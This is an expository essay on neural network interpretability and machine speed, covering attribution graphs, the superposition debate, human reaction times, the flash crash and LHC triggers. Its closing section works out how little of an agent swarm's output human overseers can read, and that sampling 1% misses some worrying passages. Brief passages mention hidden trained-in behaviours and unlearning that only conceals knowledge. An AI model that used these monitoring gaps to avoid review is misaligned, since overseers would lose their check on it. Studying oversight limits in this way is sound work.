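Researchers can't explain an answer from a list of features alone, because they also need to know which features activated which others. In 2025 Anthropic published a method that draws these connections for a single prompt in a diagram called an attribution graph.

The researchers first train a variant of the sparse autoencoder called a transcoder. It learns to compute a layer's output from its input using sparse features, so it can replace the layer's neurons. The researchers then run the original model on the prompt and record which features are active. They also record the attention pattern and the transcoder's error, and hold both fixed. Attention is the mechanism by which a language model moves information from one token to another, and the error is the difference between the transcoder's output and the real layer's output.

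Fixing these quantities gets around the problem of non-linearity for this one prompt. The input to each active feature is now a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, and each contribution is

(activation of the earlier feature) × (strength of the connection)

The researchers calculate all the contributions, discard those with little influence on the answer, and group features with similar meanings. The result is a graph running from the words of the prompt to the next token. This graph is a hypothesis about the original model, which the researchers test by suppressing or swapping features in that model.

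Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and the word "capital" activated features that promote the name of a capital city. Together, the Texas and capital features promoted "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model identified the state as an intermediate step, although the graph also contained a weaker direct route from Dallas to Austin. Another graph showed that the model added two numbers by a method quite different from the one it described when asked.

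These examples are the successful cases. The researchers reported that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then the graphs captured only a fraction of what the model was doing. Reading one graph took a few hours for a prompt of a few dozen words. The graphs leave the parts of the computation in their error terms unexplained.

Another approach is to train a network that is easier to trace from the start. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), an OpenAI team trained small language models while forcing nearly all of their weights to be zero, so that each unit had only a few connections. One task was to close a piece of quoted text in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The team found a small circuit, or set of connected units, that performs this task. Early units detect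 a quotation mark and register whether it is single or double. An attention step then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text, where the model outputs the matching mark. The circuit still worked after the team removed the rest of the model, and the model failed at the task without the circuit.

Circuits in the sparse models were on average about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar accuracy. But sparse models are very expensive to train relative to their capabilities, and these were tiny by commercial standards. The work is better evidence that researchers can build a readable network than that they can read existing ones.

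### Was superposition the wrong diagnosis?

Nick Cammarata, working with Olah at OpenAI, helped discover the evidence for superposition in InceptionV1. He is now at Goodfire, and in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) he argues, as a working hypothesis, that he and his colleagues misread that evidence. If he is right, researchers have spent years building tools to untangle networks that did not need it.

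According to him, the cat and car neuron detects a V shape. The journalist Gao Yunyi (高允毅) reports in *推翻一切！* ("Overturning Everything!", 2026) that foxes' pointed faces, flames and the V-shaped jets of a fireboat also activate the neuron, while round things such as balls and wheels push its activation below zero. Earlier researchers had looked mainly at what raised the activation most. Feature visualisation misled them further, because InceptionV1 was trained on so many pictures of cats and dogs that whiskers and fur appeared in the artificial images.

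The V-shape explanation makes predictions about new pictures, including which ones should lower the activation. This makes it better than an explanation that only identifies something the original pictures have in common, since a researcher who looks for long enough might find a common feature in any odd collection.

Cammarata also revisits a circuit that he and Olah had presented as superposition. A feature for cars seemed to spread into a group of unrelated dog neurons, and they concluded that the network was storing the feature there for later neurons to retrieve. He now reports that no later neuron retrieves the car feature from those neurons. According to Gao Yunyi, the new experiments indicate that the supposed dog neurons detect objects that face the camera and look the same on both sides, which applies to cars as well as dogs. Cammarata knows of no other published circuit of the kind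 he and Olah thought they had found.

Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 had been easy to interpret, which he blames on faults in the network's design. When he trained a version with later improvements to the architecture, keeping the size and the training data the same, 99 to 100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Researchers had designed those improvements to help deep layers learn, and readability was a side effect. This is probably his strongest evidence, because the problem disappeared without any added neurons, so a shortage of neurons cannot explain it.

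Cammarata then trained versions of the repaired network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly readable throughout, although the superposition hypothesis implies that a network short of neurons should start to combine unrelated things. The smaller networks had broader concepts. For example, one neuron responded to many kinds of car, while larger networks had several neurons for particular kinds. In a harsher test that Gao Yunyi describes, Cammarata replaced 480 neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1 with only 10 and trained the network again from scratch. All 10 were readable. One of them responded to curves and rings, replacing ten earlier neurons that had each detected curves at a particular angle.

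The second test is less decisive than it looks. Sharing worked in the two-dimensional example only because the concepts seldom occurred together. Curves at different angles appear together in nearly every photograph, so representing them with the same few neurons would cause constant interference, and a defender of superposition would not expect a network to do it. Rare and specific concepts, such as the names of minor politicians, would make a better test, and language models have many more of them.

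### From image networks to language models

In 2023, the neurons of language models looked hard to interpret. Researchers at Anthropic scored neurons in a small model from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. At OpenAI, Cammarata had started a project that used GPT-4 to write explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of a GPT-2 model. The team tested how well each explanation predicted the neuron's activations. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that only 5,203 explanations, about 1.7%, accounted for more than half of the variation.

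Cammarata's new figures are for Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls them its two poles. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with minor related ones, that about 7% have two related jobs, and that only 2 to 4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for much larger models, including Kimi K3.

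The 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable, because they come from different tests on different models. The 2023 project tested whether a short explanation could predict a neuron's activations across a range of text, while the new audit tested whether the things that activate a pole belong together. Cammarata warns that the audit is preliminary, and that its result depends on what counts as one job and how far into weak activations the auditor looks. For instance, a neuron that responds to the *Titanic* also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines, which some auditors would call one job and others three.

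He explains most of the remaining cases that look polysemantic by what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron learns one job during training and then extends to related ones. One neuron first detected the sound "iy", then grew to detect "diy" and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain the sound. The combination would look arbitrary to someone who saw only the end result, but each step makes sense. A researcher can hope to follow such a chain of related meanings, whereas superposition packs meanings together arbitrarily, so knowing one does not help predict the others.

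In November 2026 Goodfire followed the essay with a technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons, called experts. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts to zero on each forward pass, the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. They also traced what activates each neuron and how later parts of the network use its output, and sorted these roles into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered overwhelmingly more than the others. They acknowledge that some neurons really are polysemantic.

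They then had AI agents write a description of each neuron. Using only the description, a second model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When the researchers switched a neuron off in passages where it was strongly active and substituted the second model's imitation of its values, they repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The second model could also write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

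The last of these results is impressive, since a vague description would hardly beat 10 billion tokens of real text. The 95% is easier to achieve than it sounds. Suppose a neuron is strongly active in one passage out of a thousand, and the second model wrongly flags 5% of the others. It would raise about 50 false alarms for every passage it correctly identified.

inneratom-ai (2026) also challenges the sparsity result in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, pointing out that it comes from one model and that Tigges and colleagues left untouched one expert that is active for every token. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons rather than 7.8%. inneratom-ai then measured 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in loss, and found that larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of the neurons they had. Across Google's Gemma 3 family,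 the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the number of neurons needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. An explanation of a single token has to cover all the neurons needed for it, so by this measure larger models are harder to explain.

Researchers outside Goodfire have also found support for studying neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic examined what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, one neuron is active for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking program and the other about the author of a Gospel. The program is called John the Ripper, and in both cases the neuron promotes the token "John". An automatic description based only on what activated the neuron did not mention John. In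 the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

Superposition may still occur elsewhere in a language model. Each layer reads from and adds to a running list of numbers called the residual stream. In GPT-2 Small the list has 768 entries, but 36,864 neurons write to it, each in its own fixed direction. At most 768 of those directions can be perpendicular to one another, so many have to overlap. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, thinks the stream is compressed in something like this way but the neurons are not. She argues that the need for compression is much greater in the stream, and that compression everywhere would produce too much interference. If she is right, Cammarata may be correct about the neurons without having shown that the idea of superposition was entirely mistaken.

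### How 90% and 0.01% can both be asserted

Reactions to the essay ranged from calling it a great moment in the history of science to dismissing it, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report of 19 October. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and thought it made no progress on the field's hard problems. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but did not think it changed the big picture much. Jacob Hilton of the non-profit Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and objected that the essay would give the public an unrealistic idea of the field's progress.

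Potts's complaint about a hunch is somewhat weaker now, because he made it three weeks before Tigges and colleagues released their measurements. Potts (2025) is not pessimistic about the field, and argues in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that networks ought to be easier to understand than living things, since they are closed, deterministic systems that people have built. His second point, that the problems remain as hard as before, is more serious, and Hilton makes it bluntly with a figure.

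Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% sound incompatible, but they are about different things. Cammarata counts neurons whose job somebody can name. Hilton's figure is best read as a rough judgement of how much of the whole computation anybody can account for. It is possible to do very well on the first and very badly on the second, as the small network that computes XOR shows. It has two hidden units, and both have clear labels: h₁ counts the inputs that are on, and h₂ is active only when both are on. Now keep those two units and change only how the output unit combines them:

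| Output | Result for (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) | What the network computes |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ − 2h₂ | 0, 1, 1, 0 | exactly one input is on |
| h₁ − h₂ | 0, 1, 1, 1 | at least one input is on |
| h₂ | 0, 0, 0, 1 | both inputs are on |

These three networks have the same hidden units but compute different functions. Someone who had named every hidden unit would still have to find out how the output unit combines them to know which function a network computes. In a language model, that question arises for hundreds of thousands of neurons at once, and for the attention mechanism, which neuron labels do not cover.

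The largest Gemma 3 model needs 286,000 neurons for a token. If 2 to 4% of them were not understood, roughly 5,700 to 11,400 neurons would be unexplained. This is only an illustration, because the percentage is Cammarata's estimate for a different model. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons. Most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact, so a researcher can read them, but each one explains little of the answer.

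Naming neurons is still very useful. Researchers must know what the parts are before they can work out how they combine, and if Cammarata is right, they can find those parts without training a second network. According to *Media Monitor*, he concedes that some readers have taken his claims too far and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

Descriptions also have to be accurate on unfamiliar inputs. Anyone who described Pomerleau's network from pictures of ordinary highway, for example, would have had no reason to mention guardrails. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) replies to Goodfire that people wanted to look inside networks largely to anticipate bad behaviour. The post proposes trying the neuron descriptions on gibberish, on attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules, and on new patterns that the model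 has to learn from the prompt. It also suggests requiring an explanation to predict the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt would.

### More than one circuit for the same behaviour

Even when researchers go beyond labels and find a circuit that reproduces what a network does, it may not be the only one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) trained networks on logical functions such as XOR, keeping them small enough that they could list every candidate explanation and test it by the field's usual standards. Many circuits reproduced a network's behaviour perfectly. A single circuit could also have several interpretations, and several different algorithms could match the same network equally well.

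It is easy to construct an example from two earlier networks. One computed XOR by counting the inputs, with hidden units h₁ and h₂. The other measured the difference between them, with two hidden units that are here renamed h₃ and h₄. Put all four units into one network and average the two results:

y = ½(h₁ − 2h₂) + ½(h₃ + h₄)

If any output above 0.25 counts as "on", the network is right in all four cases. Removing h₃ and h₄ by setting them to zero lowers each output of 1 to 0.5, which still counts as "on", so the network is still right in all four. A researcher could conclude that the network works by counting. But removing h₁ and h₂ instead gives the same results, so a second researcher could conclude, with equally good evidence, that it works by measuring a difference.

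The two circuits can give different outputs on new inputs. If each input is 0.5, the counting circuit gives "on" and the difference circuit gives "off". The full network also gives "on", so the second researcher's explanation would predict the wrong output, even though it had passed every test.

In this four-unit network, a careful researcher could easily remove each pair in turn, notice that neither is necessary, and report that the network does both. A large model has far too many combinations to try, and it is not always clear what should count as a separate circuit. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) set out to explain how circuits compete during training, but ended up arguing that the real source of confusion is where one circuit stops and another begins, and that the theory's predictions change with the answer.

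Méloux and colleagues ask whether an explanation needs to be unique. For some purposes, it might be enough that an explanation lets people predict a network's behaviour and change it as they intend. Parts of the field were already moving this way. Nanda, Smith and colleagues (2025) reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular safety problems and measuring whether their methods helped.

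By that standard, researchers had achieved little by 2025. When an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model excessively flattering, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the standing instructions. Potts observed that, as far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit or set of weights responsible. He wrote that he still could not point to a success story in safety.

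Researchers now have some modest results. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons by what activates them and what they contribute, and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search, but usually worse than a classifier trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find behaviours that someone had trained into a model and hidden. Shone and Dunlap then examined models that other researchers had trained to forget dangerous knowledge about hacking. Tests of the models' answers suggested that the knowledge was gone, but the neurons indicated that most of the methods had only hidden it.

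## How fast do networks decide, and what does speed put out of human reach?

Anthropic's researchers needed a few hours to read one attribution graph, which explains how a model produced a single token. The model produces that token in a fraction of a second. Some media theorists count this speed among the reasons why neural networks are black boxes. If they are right, a network might work too quickly for people to follow even after somebody had named all of its parts.

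### The argument from media theory

In an interview with Parikka, *Ernst on Time-Critical Media*, the German media theorist Wolfgang Ernst defines time-critical events as those in which exact timing decides whether a process succeeds. Electronic television is one of his examples. A receiver had to draw every line of the picture in step with the transmitter, and the picture broke up if the two drifted apart. A printed page doesn't depend on timing in this way, because the letters stay in place until somebody reads them. Ernst adds that human consciousness can hardly follow signals that travel at electronic speed. Such processes are micro-temporal, meaning that they happen in intervals too short for humans to perceive.

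In *Time-Criticality*, Ernst borrows an illustration from the Danish physicist Hans Christian Ørsted, who described a vibrating string in 1808. If the string moves slowly enough, the eye can follow each swing. As it speeds up, the swings blur into a filled space. When it moves faster still, the ear hears a tone, which rises until the vibrations are too quick to hear. A listener can tell that one note is higher than another without being able to count the vibrations that make the difference.

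In Urbanomic's *Feed-Forward*, the American media theorist Mark Hansen similarly describes his interest in computational processes that run on timescales outside those of human perception. In *The Operational Present of Sensibility*, Hansen (2016) takes up an observation from historians of science that people can still gain access to very fast processes. A machine registers the process and gives them something they can perceive, without any improvement in their senses. An oscilloscope, for instance, can draw a steady curve of an electrical pulse that lasted a millionth of a second.

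Sudmann applies these ideas to neural networks. In *Artificial Neural Networks, Postdigital Infrastructures and the Politics of Temporality* (2021), he says that their black-box status has many aspects, including the opacity of the network itself, the complicated industry that produces the networks, and the "tremendous speed" of decision-making processes that operate below the threshold of human perception. He cites both Ernst and Hansen on speed, but does not present it as the cause of the opacity. His earlier essay on deep learning as a black box mentions speed only in connection with learning and innovation. Its example is AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself the board game Go in three days and then beat an older version of the program by 100 games to 0.

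*Intervals of Intervention* (Sprenger, 2021) introduces the term "micro-decisions" for automated choices that computers make in huge numbers and in intervals too short for human attention. Sprenger stresses that each one still takes some time, and what matters is how that time compares with the time a person would need.

### How long a person takes

Simple reaction time, the most basic measure of human speed, is the delay between a signal, such as a light coming on, and a person's response. Francis Galton measured it in the 19th century and reported times below 190 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) in young people. *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time* (Woods, Wyma and colleagues, 2015) reports that recent large studies have found longer times, partly because the computers that run the tests add delays. A fifth of a second, or 200 milliseconds, is a reasonable round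 figure.

People need longer if they have to choose between responses. In 1952 the psychologist William Edmund Hick sat people in front of as many as ten lamps, each with its own key, and asked them to press the key that matched whichever lamp came on. The relation he found, which psychologists now call Hick's law, is

T = b log₂(n + 1)

where T is the reaction time, n is the number of equally likely lamps and b is a constant for the person. By this formula, three lamps take twice as long as one, and seven take three times as long.

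More recent work breaks a single choice into stages. Weindel and colleagues, in *Decision-making components and times revealed by the single-trial electroencephalogram*, recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 26 people while they judged which of two striped patches had the higher contrast. The researchers looked for brief patterns of activity that recurred in every trial, allowing the timing to vary from one trial to the next. Five such events were enough to account for the recordings. The durations below are the baseline estimates from their statistical model:

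| Interval | Duration | What the researchers think happens |
|---|---|---|
| Patches appear to first event | 35 ms | The earliest visual processing |
| First to second event | 72 ms | Encoding of the image |
| Second to third event | 94 ms | Encoding of the image |
| Third to fourth event | 260 ms | Decision |
| Fourth to fifth event | 82 ms | Decision |
| Fifth event to key press | 13 ms | Movement |

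The total is 556 milliseconds. Encoding ends after about 200, and the decision takes most of the rest. The decision is also the most flexible part, since asking people to favour accuracy over speed added about 175 milliseconds to the longest interval.

None of these figures shows when a person becomes aware of what they see. Herzog, Kammer and Scharnowski (2016), in *Time Slices*, argue that awareness comes surprisingly late. Their main evidence is an experiment with two pairs of vertical bars. The bars in one pair were slightly out of line, and those in the other were out of line in the opposite direction. The pairs appeared in quick succession at the same spot, for 60 milliseconds altogether, and people saw a single, blended pair. A magnetic pulse to the back of the head could change which pair dominated the blend, even up to 400 milliseconds after the bars appeared. The researchers infer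 that the conscious percept had not formed by then.

In their model, the brain first analyses a scene unconsciously and in fine detail, and the result then becomes conscious all at once. They compare this to a digital watch, which counts the rapid oscillations of a quartz crystal but changes its display only once a minute. Under this model, people can act on something before they are aware of it, as in a fight-or-flight reflex. It would also explain why the senses can register time differences much shorter than 400 milliseconds, such as the gap between two clicks 1 to 3 milliseconds apart or two flashes about 25 milliseconds apart.

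The figure of 400 milliseconds comes from one kind of experiment and does not establish a fixed delay for all perception. The pulse might also have altered people's memory of what they had seen rather than the perception itself. But the research shows that "faster than human perception" can mean several things. A machine that takes 30 milliseconds is slow compared with the ear's ability to separate clicks, but far too quick for anybody to press a button in response. Much of what happens in a person's own brain is also micro-temporal in this sense. Ernst points out that nobody could analyse how long signals take to travel through human nerves until sensitive enough instruments became available in the 19th century.

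### How long a network takes

A network's speed depends on whether one times a single operation, a forward pass, a whole answer or a long task. Pomerleau's driving network needs about 4,000 multiplications for a forward pass. A chip that does one multiplication per nanosecond (a billionth of a second) would finish them in four microseconds (millionths of a second), compared with eleven hours for a person with a calculator.

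The 70-billion-parameter language model needs about 140 billion operations for each token. The same chip would take 140 seconds to do them one at a time. Writing 100 tokens a second, a plausible speed for a commercial service, requires about 14,000 operations every nanosecond. The hardware can do this because the units within a layer do not depend on one another, so thousands of small circuits can work on them at once. Sudmann considers this massive parallelism the essential characteristic of neural networks.

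Parallelism has limits, though, because each layer needs the output of the layer before it, and a language model cannot start on a token until it has chosen the previous one. At 100 tokens a second, an answer of 1,000 tokens takes 10 seconds. If the model first writes a chain of thought of 20,000 tokens, the user waits more than three minutes.

An AI agent, a model that works through a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser, can take far longer. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics. MIT Technology Review's *1万のAIエージェントがミレニアム懸賞問題を解決、人間の数学者に残る役割は？* (2026) ("10,000 AI agents solve a Millennium Prize Problem: what role is left for human mathematicians?") reports that about 10,000 agents worked on it for several days. This was quick for mathematics, since two mathematicians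 using publicly available models had spent a year on the problem without fully solving it. But it was not micro-temporal, because people at OpenAI had time to think overnight about whether to switch the agents off.

| Process | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| One multiplication on a chip | 1 nanosecond |
| A person tells two flashes apart | 25 milliseconds |
| A network in a self-driving car processes one input | tens of milliseconds |
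| A person reacts to a light | 200 milliseconds |
| A percept becomes conscious, in the time slices model | up to 400 milliseconds |
| A person compares two striped patches | 550 milliseconds |
| A language model writes 1,000 tokens | 10 seconds |
| Training a network | hours to weeks |
| OpenAI's agents solve the mathematical problem | several days |

The figures for self-driving cars and for training come from Sudmann, who adds that preparing the training data can take months or years. People therefore have plenty of time to watch a network learn, and speed has little to do with Stein and Raidl's complaint that researchers cannot predict how a training run will go.

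### Hard inputs take no longer than easy ones

A person's speed can also show how sure they are. A radiologist who pauses over a scan is probably unsure of it, and a colleague who notices the pause has a reason to look again. Standard image networks perform the same number of operations on every picture, so a blurred picture takes as long as a clear one and the timing gives no sign of doubt.

In *The neural network RTNet exhibits the signatures of human perceptual decision-making* (2024), Rafiei, Shekhar and Rahnev showed 60 people pictures of handwritten digits from 1 to 8, partly hidden by visual noise, and asked them to identify each digit. All 60 took longer on average over the noisier pictures. Each picture appeared twice, and people changed their answer the second time for 36% of the pictures on average, whereas a standard network always gives the same answer to the same picture.

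The researchers then built a network, RTNet, that behaves more like a person. It processes a picture several times, each time with a slightly different random set of weights. After each pass it adds the evidence for each digit to a running total, and it stops when one total reaches a threshold. For example, suppose the threshold is 3. If each pass over a clear picture adds about 1 to the total for the right digit, the network stops after three passes. If each pass over a noisy picture adds only 0.3, it needs ten passes. The researchers trained 60 versions of RTNet, and 58 of them took longer over the harder pictures.

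Language models fall in between. Each token takes a similar amount of work, whether it completes an easy sentence or a difficult proof, but the model can write more tokens before it answers. A long chain of thought may therefore be a rough sign of a hard question, though the time per token is very little guide to difficulty.

### Would a slower network be easier to understand?

Speed is neither necessary nor sufficient for prediction opacity, as we can see by changing only the speed. The person with the calculator works through Pomerleau's network about ten billion times more slowly than the chip does, and still does not discover that the network relies on the grass. The small XOR network that counts its inputs would be no harder to explain if it ran a billion times faster than anyone could follow.

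An engineer who keeps the weights, the input and a record of any random choices can rerun the same forward pass later, stop it after any layer and study the activations for as long as they like, so nobody has to slow the network down while it is working. Psychologists lack this advantage because they cannot make a person repeat a decision in exactly the same state of mind, as the inconsistent answers in Rafiei and colleagues' experiment illustrate.

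Exact replay takes some care because computers round their results, so the order of a long sum can affect the total. In a common number format, 10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶ + 1 gives 1 when added from left to right, but 0 if the computer adds the 1 to −10¹⁶ first, because the 1 is lost in rounding. Parallel hardware does not always add numbers in the same order. The differences are usually tiny, but in a language model they can occasionally change which of two tokens with nearly equal scores is selected, and all the text after that token may then change. Engineers can avoid this by fixing the order of the sums, which usually slows the computation, or by saving the tokens selected in the original run.

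Ernst's own history of sound supports the case for replay. Before Edison's phonograph, listeners could hear a sound only once, as it happened. The phonograph let them repeat it at will, and Ernst writes that sound then suddenly lost its time-criticality. A logged forward pass can also be replayed at will.

Perceiving a decision as it happens is different from replaying it, and a media theorist could answer that the argument was always about that experience. But people can't perceive a pocket calculator's steps as they happen either, and few would call it a black box because of its speed. A more serious limitation of replay is that it only reproduces the same numbers more slowly, and people may not be able to think with them in that form.

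### Too fast to stop

Replaying a decision afterwards cannot prevent it. Sprenger describes a 2016 video from a Dutch motorway in which a Tesla sounds a warning and begins to brake while the road ahead still looks normal. A few seconds later, the two vehicles ahead collide. A recent software update had enabled the car's radar to detect vehicles hidden behind the one in front by bouncing its signal off the road beneath that vehicle.

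The driver had no chance to make that decision. At 30 metres a second (108 kilometres an hour), a car covers 6 metres in the 200 milliseconds of a simple reaction such as pressing a button, and recognising a hazard and moving a foot to the brake take longer. If a network needs 30 milliseconds, the car travels less than a metre in that time, although the sensors and brakes add delays. The driver also could not see the hidden vehicle. Sprenger accepts that a driver with a clear view might have reacted, but thinks the delay between anticipating the crash and braking would probably still have been too long.

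The stock market crash of 6 May 2010, now known as the flash crash, shows the effects of speed more clearly, because the program at its centre was not opaque. According to a joint report by the two American market regulators, a large fund set out to sell 75,000 futures contracts on a leading share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program matched its sales to 9% of the trading volume in the previous minute, without regard to price or time. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and passed them rapidly back and forth. This pushed up the volume, so the fund's program sold even faster. In one 14-second stretch, the high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more than before.

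At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange suspended trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price stopped falling and soon began to recover. But many individual shares kept falling for several minutes, and some traded for a penny.

These algorithms were not neural networks. The fund's program followed a rule that fits into one sentence, and the trouble came from how quickly the programs responded to one another. Even the pause was automatic, since no official could have recognised the problem and acted within those few seconds. The safeguard's designers had decided in advance when trading should stop. Regulators then spent nearly five months working through the trading records before publishing their detailed account. Economists, who can study the crash without that time pressure, still disagree about how much each trader contributed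 to it.

Smaller events of this kind were common. For their 2013 paper *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, Neil Johnson and colleagues examined American share prices from 2006 to early 2011. They counted a crash whenever a share price fell at least ten times without rising in between and lost more than 0.8% in total, all within 1.5 seconds. A spike was the equivalent rise. They found 18,520 crashes and spikes, or about 14 per trading day. The statistical pattern of their sizes changed for the shortest events, below roughly 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 for spikes. Johnson and colleagues took this as a sign that people could no longer take part at such speeds, leaving machines to trade with each other. They noted that a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to realise that her king is in checkmate.

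The study provides good evidence that prices often moved too fast for anyone to intervene, but weaker evidence about the cause. Golub, Keane and Poon, who studied similar events in 2012, blamed the market's rules, particularly a type of order that traders can send to a single exchange without first looking for a better price elsewhere. The exchanges had kept records, so Johnson's team could later study thousands of events that nobody had been able to follow at the time.

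Unlike the traders, Pomerleau had time to intervene. When his vehicle swerved, he could grab the wheel without knowing what role the grass had played. People can sometimes stop a system they don't understand, though in other cases they understand it only after it is too late to stop. More time helps with both stopping and understanding a system, but people may not use it well.

### Data that no longer exist

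Engineers cannot replay a decision if they have not kept the input. The detectors at the Large Hadron Collider discard most of their data by design, because no storage system could keep up with all of it. Bunches of protons cross inside them about 40 million times a second, or once every 25 nanoseconds, and each crossing can produce dozens of collisions. At CMS, one of the large detectors, the first stage of selection, which physicists call a trigger, has about four microseconds to decide whether to keep the data from a crossing. About 160 more crossings take place in that time, so the electronics hold the data in a short queue. The trigger passes on about 100,000 crossings a second, or one in 400. Later stages run on ordinary computers and discard most of what remains.

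Some of the selection now depends on neural networks. An ordinary processor would be too slow, so engineers build the network into a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits they can rearrange. They give many of the multiplications their own circuits so that they run at the same time, and save space by removing weak connections and storing each weight with only a few digits. A small network on such a chip can complete a forward pass in about 100 nanoseconds. In 2024, CMS physicists began collecting data with a network called AXOL1TL, which learns what typical crossings look like and gives high scores to unusual ones. They hope it will catch signs of new physics that nobody has thought to look for.

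A percept may take 400 milliseconds to become conscious. In that time, about 16 million crossings occur, and the first stage of the trigger keeps 40,000 of them. Physicists can rerun the network on any of those 40,000 and study why it gave the crossing a high score. They cannot do this for rejected crossings, because the detector has already overwritten the data.

Physicists can partly check what the trigger discards in two ways. They can run simulated collisions through a copy of the network to see which ones it would reject, but a simulation contains only the physics that somebody has put into it. They also keep a small random sample of crossings, whether or not the trigger selects them. This sample represents the common discarded events well, but not the rare ones. If it includes one crossing in a million, and a new particle appears once an hour without the trigger ever selecting it, the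 physicists would have to run the collider for about a million hours, or 114 years, before they could expect to find one in the sample.

Collisions happen so often that physicists would have to discard most of the data even without neural networks, and for decades they did so using rules that people had written. They can tell from a written rule roughly what they are missing. If the trigger keeps only crossings with a particle above a certain energy, for instance, they know that the discarded crossings had no such particle. A network's weights provide no such description, so physicists cannot tell from them what was lost, and they cannot examine the discarded data to find out.

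### Situations that happen only once

Even with a complete log, engineers cannot answer every question about a decision. Suppose an engineer has everything the Tesla's sensors recorded on the Dutch motorway. They can rerun the software on those recordings to find out which signals made the car brake, but they cannot be certain what would have happened if it had not braked. The car would have been in a different place a second later, and its sensors would have recorded something else.

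The flash crash raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. Investigators can rerun the fund's program on the day's recorded volumes and confirm that it would place the same orders. But if the program had been different, other traders would have responded differently, and the recorded prices would no longer apply. A simulation can estimate those responses, but the result depends on assumptions about how the traders behave. This problem would exist at any speed. Historians, who have no log to rerun, face it when they ask what would have happened if a general had waited a day before attacking.

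### More text than anyone can read

Language-model agents create a different problem. They write in ordinary words, at a pace not hopelessly far from human reading speed, and their operators can save everything they write, but there may be far too much of it for people to read.

OpenAI's team of 10,000 agents gives a sense of the scale. Assume that each agent writes 100 tokens a second. At three quarters of a word per token, together they produce

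10,000 × 100 × 0.75 = 750,000 words per second

or 45 million words a minute. Psychologists long believed that people read silently at about 300 words a minute, according to *No Correlation Between Articulation Speed and Silent Reading Rate*. A 2019 review by Marc Brysbaert put the average for non-fiction lower, at 238. At that rate, the number of readers needed to keep up is

45,000,000 ÷ 238 ≈ 190,000

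This assumes that they never stop to eat, sleep or think about what they have read. With eight-hour shifts, the job would take about 570,000 people. One person would need more than 500 years to read a single day's output.

The result depends heavily on the agents' assumed speed. Agents spend part of their time waiting for programs to run or web pages to load, and if they averaged only 10 tokens a second, 19,000 readers could keep up. If people read 300 words a minute, the original estimate would fall only to 150,000. Mathematical arguments would require more readers, because they take much longer to follow than the same number of words in a newspaper.

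Faster reading would not help much. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports that people read at 28 to 45 bits per second and that comprehension suffers above that rate. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Speech conveys about 39 bits per second across 17 languages, because languages spoken faster carry less information in each syllable. The paper also cites an estimate by Zheng and Meister that the senses take in about a billion bits per second, while a person's behaviour conveys only about 10. Other researchers dispute the figure of 10, but there is little doubt that people can see far more than they can think through. A wall of screens would show an overseer more text without helping them follow more of it.

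Agents overwhelm their overseers by writing more text than the available people can read, and speed is only half of the reason. One agent working for 10,000 days would write as much as 10,000 agents working for one day. At 100 tokens a second, even a single agent writes enough to occupy 19 readers.

They can read a sample instead. Suppose that people read a random 1% of the passages. If the agents do something worrying in 100 separate passages, the chance that the readers come across at least one of them is

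1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

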